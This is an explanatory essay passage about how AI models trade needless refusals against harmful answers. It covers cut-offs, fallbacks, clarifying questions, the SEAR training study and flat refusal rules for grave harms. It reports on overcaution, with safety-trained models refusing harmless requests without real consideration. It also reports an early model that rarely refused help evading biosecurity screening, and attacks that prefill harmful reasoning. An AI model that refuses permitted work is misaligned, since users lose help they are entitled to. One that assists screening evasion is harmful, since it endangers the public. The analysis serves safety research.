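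Another option is to hand the request to a less capable model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, flagged requests to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps went to Claude Opus 4.8, but developers using the API got a refusal unless they set up a fallback. If the weaker model's answer is 80% as useful as the stronger one's, each false alarm loses only a fifth as much value as a refusal would. Lowering the cut-off from 2 to 1 is then worthwhile if a harmful answer is more than about 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, instead of 99 times. This assumes that the weaker model can't do the same harm.

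Referring the user to a person makes sense when the right answer depends on things the assistant can't see. A pharmacist, for example, could ask the sleeping-medicine user about dose and medical history. For users under 18 who may need more support, OpenAI designed Astra to encourage contact with parents, teachers, counselors or other trusted people. But a referral helps only if the user can reach the person in time, and one that comes with no useful information is little better than a refusal.

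### Finding out more before deciding

Asking a question can reduce the uncertainty that a margin guards against. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 raises concerns earlier in a conversation than its predecessor did, for instance by asking what a requested item is for before starting work.

The value of a question depends on how well the reply separates harmless users from harmful ones. Suppose again that a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a harmless one is good, and that 2% of the people who send a certain request mean harm. That is above the 1% cut-off, so without more information the assistant should refuse. Suppose it asks about the purpose instead, and 90% of harmless users and 20% of harmful ones give a convincing reply. Only 0.45% of the users who give one mean harm, so the assistant can answer them. Even after subtracting a tenth of a harmless answer's value for the nuisance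 of the question, asking is better than refusing by about 0.39 times that value per request. Asking stops being worthwhile if more than about 40% of harmful users can lie convincingly.

Asking a question also provides some of the evidence that would be lost by refusing. This helps designers who are pessimistic about harm the most, because every reduction in uncertainty also narrows their safety margin. Designers who use expected values benefit only when the reply moves the estimate across the cut-off.

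A model can also examine a request more closely by itself. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* argues that safety-trained models often settle on a refusal without seriously considering what a request might mean. On harmful prompts, its small model, SEAR-1.5B, gets a capped reward for exploring harmful reasoning and a separate reward for answering safely. On harmless prompts, the whole output is rewarded for helpfulness. Thinking through the dangerous reading of a request is meant to help the model recognize when that reading doesn't apply.

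When the researchers added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole output, the reasoning kept getting more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. With separate rewards, the reasoning became moderately harmful and the answers stayed safe. When attackers replaced the start of the reasoning with harmful text, SEAR's answers averaged a safety score of 0.90 on one set of prompts, compared with 0.87 for a model trained only on the safety of its answers.

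The paper combines resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts in one score, the square root of the average of their squares. SEAR scored 0.930, the model trained only on answer safety scored 0.892, and an earlier model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909. This formula favors uneven performance, so a model that refused everything would score 0.71, slightly more than one that got 70% on both measures. The willingness measure also counts any reply that isn't a refusal, so it would not detect answers stripped of useful content. Still, the result suggests that a model can refuse less by judging requests better, without accepting more harm.

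### When refusal is still the better error

For the gravest harms, the argument for refusing is strong. If helping one person make a pathogen more contagious is a million times as bad as a needless refusal, then preventing one such answer easily justifies 99 needless refusals, or even 1,600. Intermediate responses, such as giving general advice or asking about the user's purpose, are also less attractive here. General advice may still help an attacker, who can collect pieces from several conversations, and a determined attacker will prepare a convincing answer to any question about purpose.

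Testers already treat a missing refusal as the more serious fault in this area. SecureBio, an organization that studies biological risks, tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the change added a second layer of protection in case the classifiers fail.

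Another advantage of a flat refusal is that the system doesn't have to estimate a one-in-a-million risk. It only has to recognize that a request belongs to a forbidden class. It can still misclassify a request, and a rule is no better than a margin at preventing harm from a confident error, but people can at least read the rule and test it.

The argument weakens as the class of refused requests gets wider, because more of those requests are harmless and refusing them can do serious harm. In cybersecurity, defenders often need the same help as attackers so that they can find and fix a flaw first. Anthropic set a narrower restriction for Claude Opus 5, which is much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. Users may ask it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which helps people defend their own software, but not in compiled programs, where such searches are more often used for attacks.
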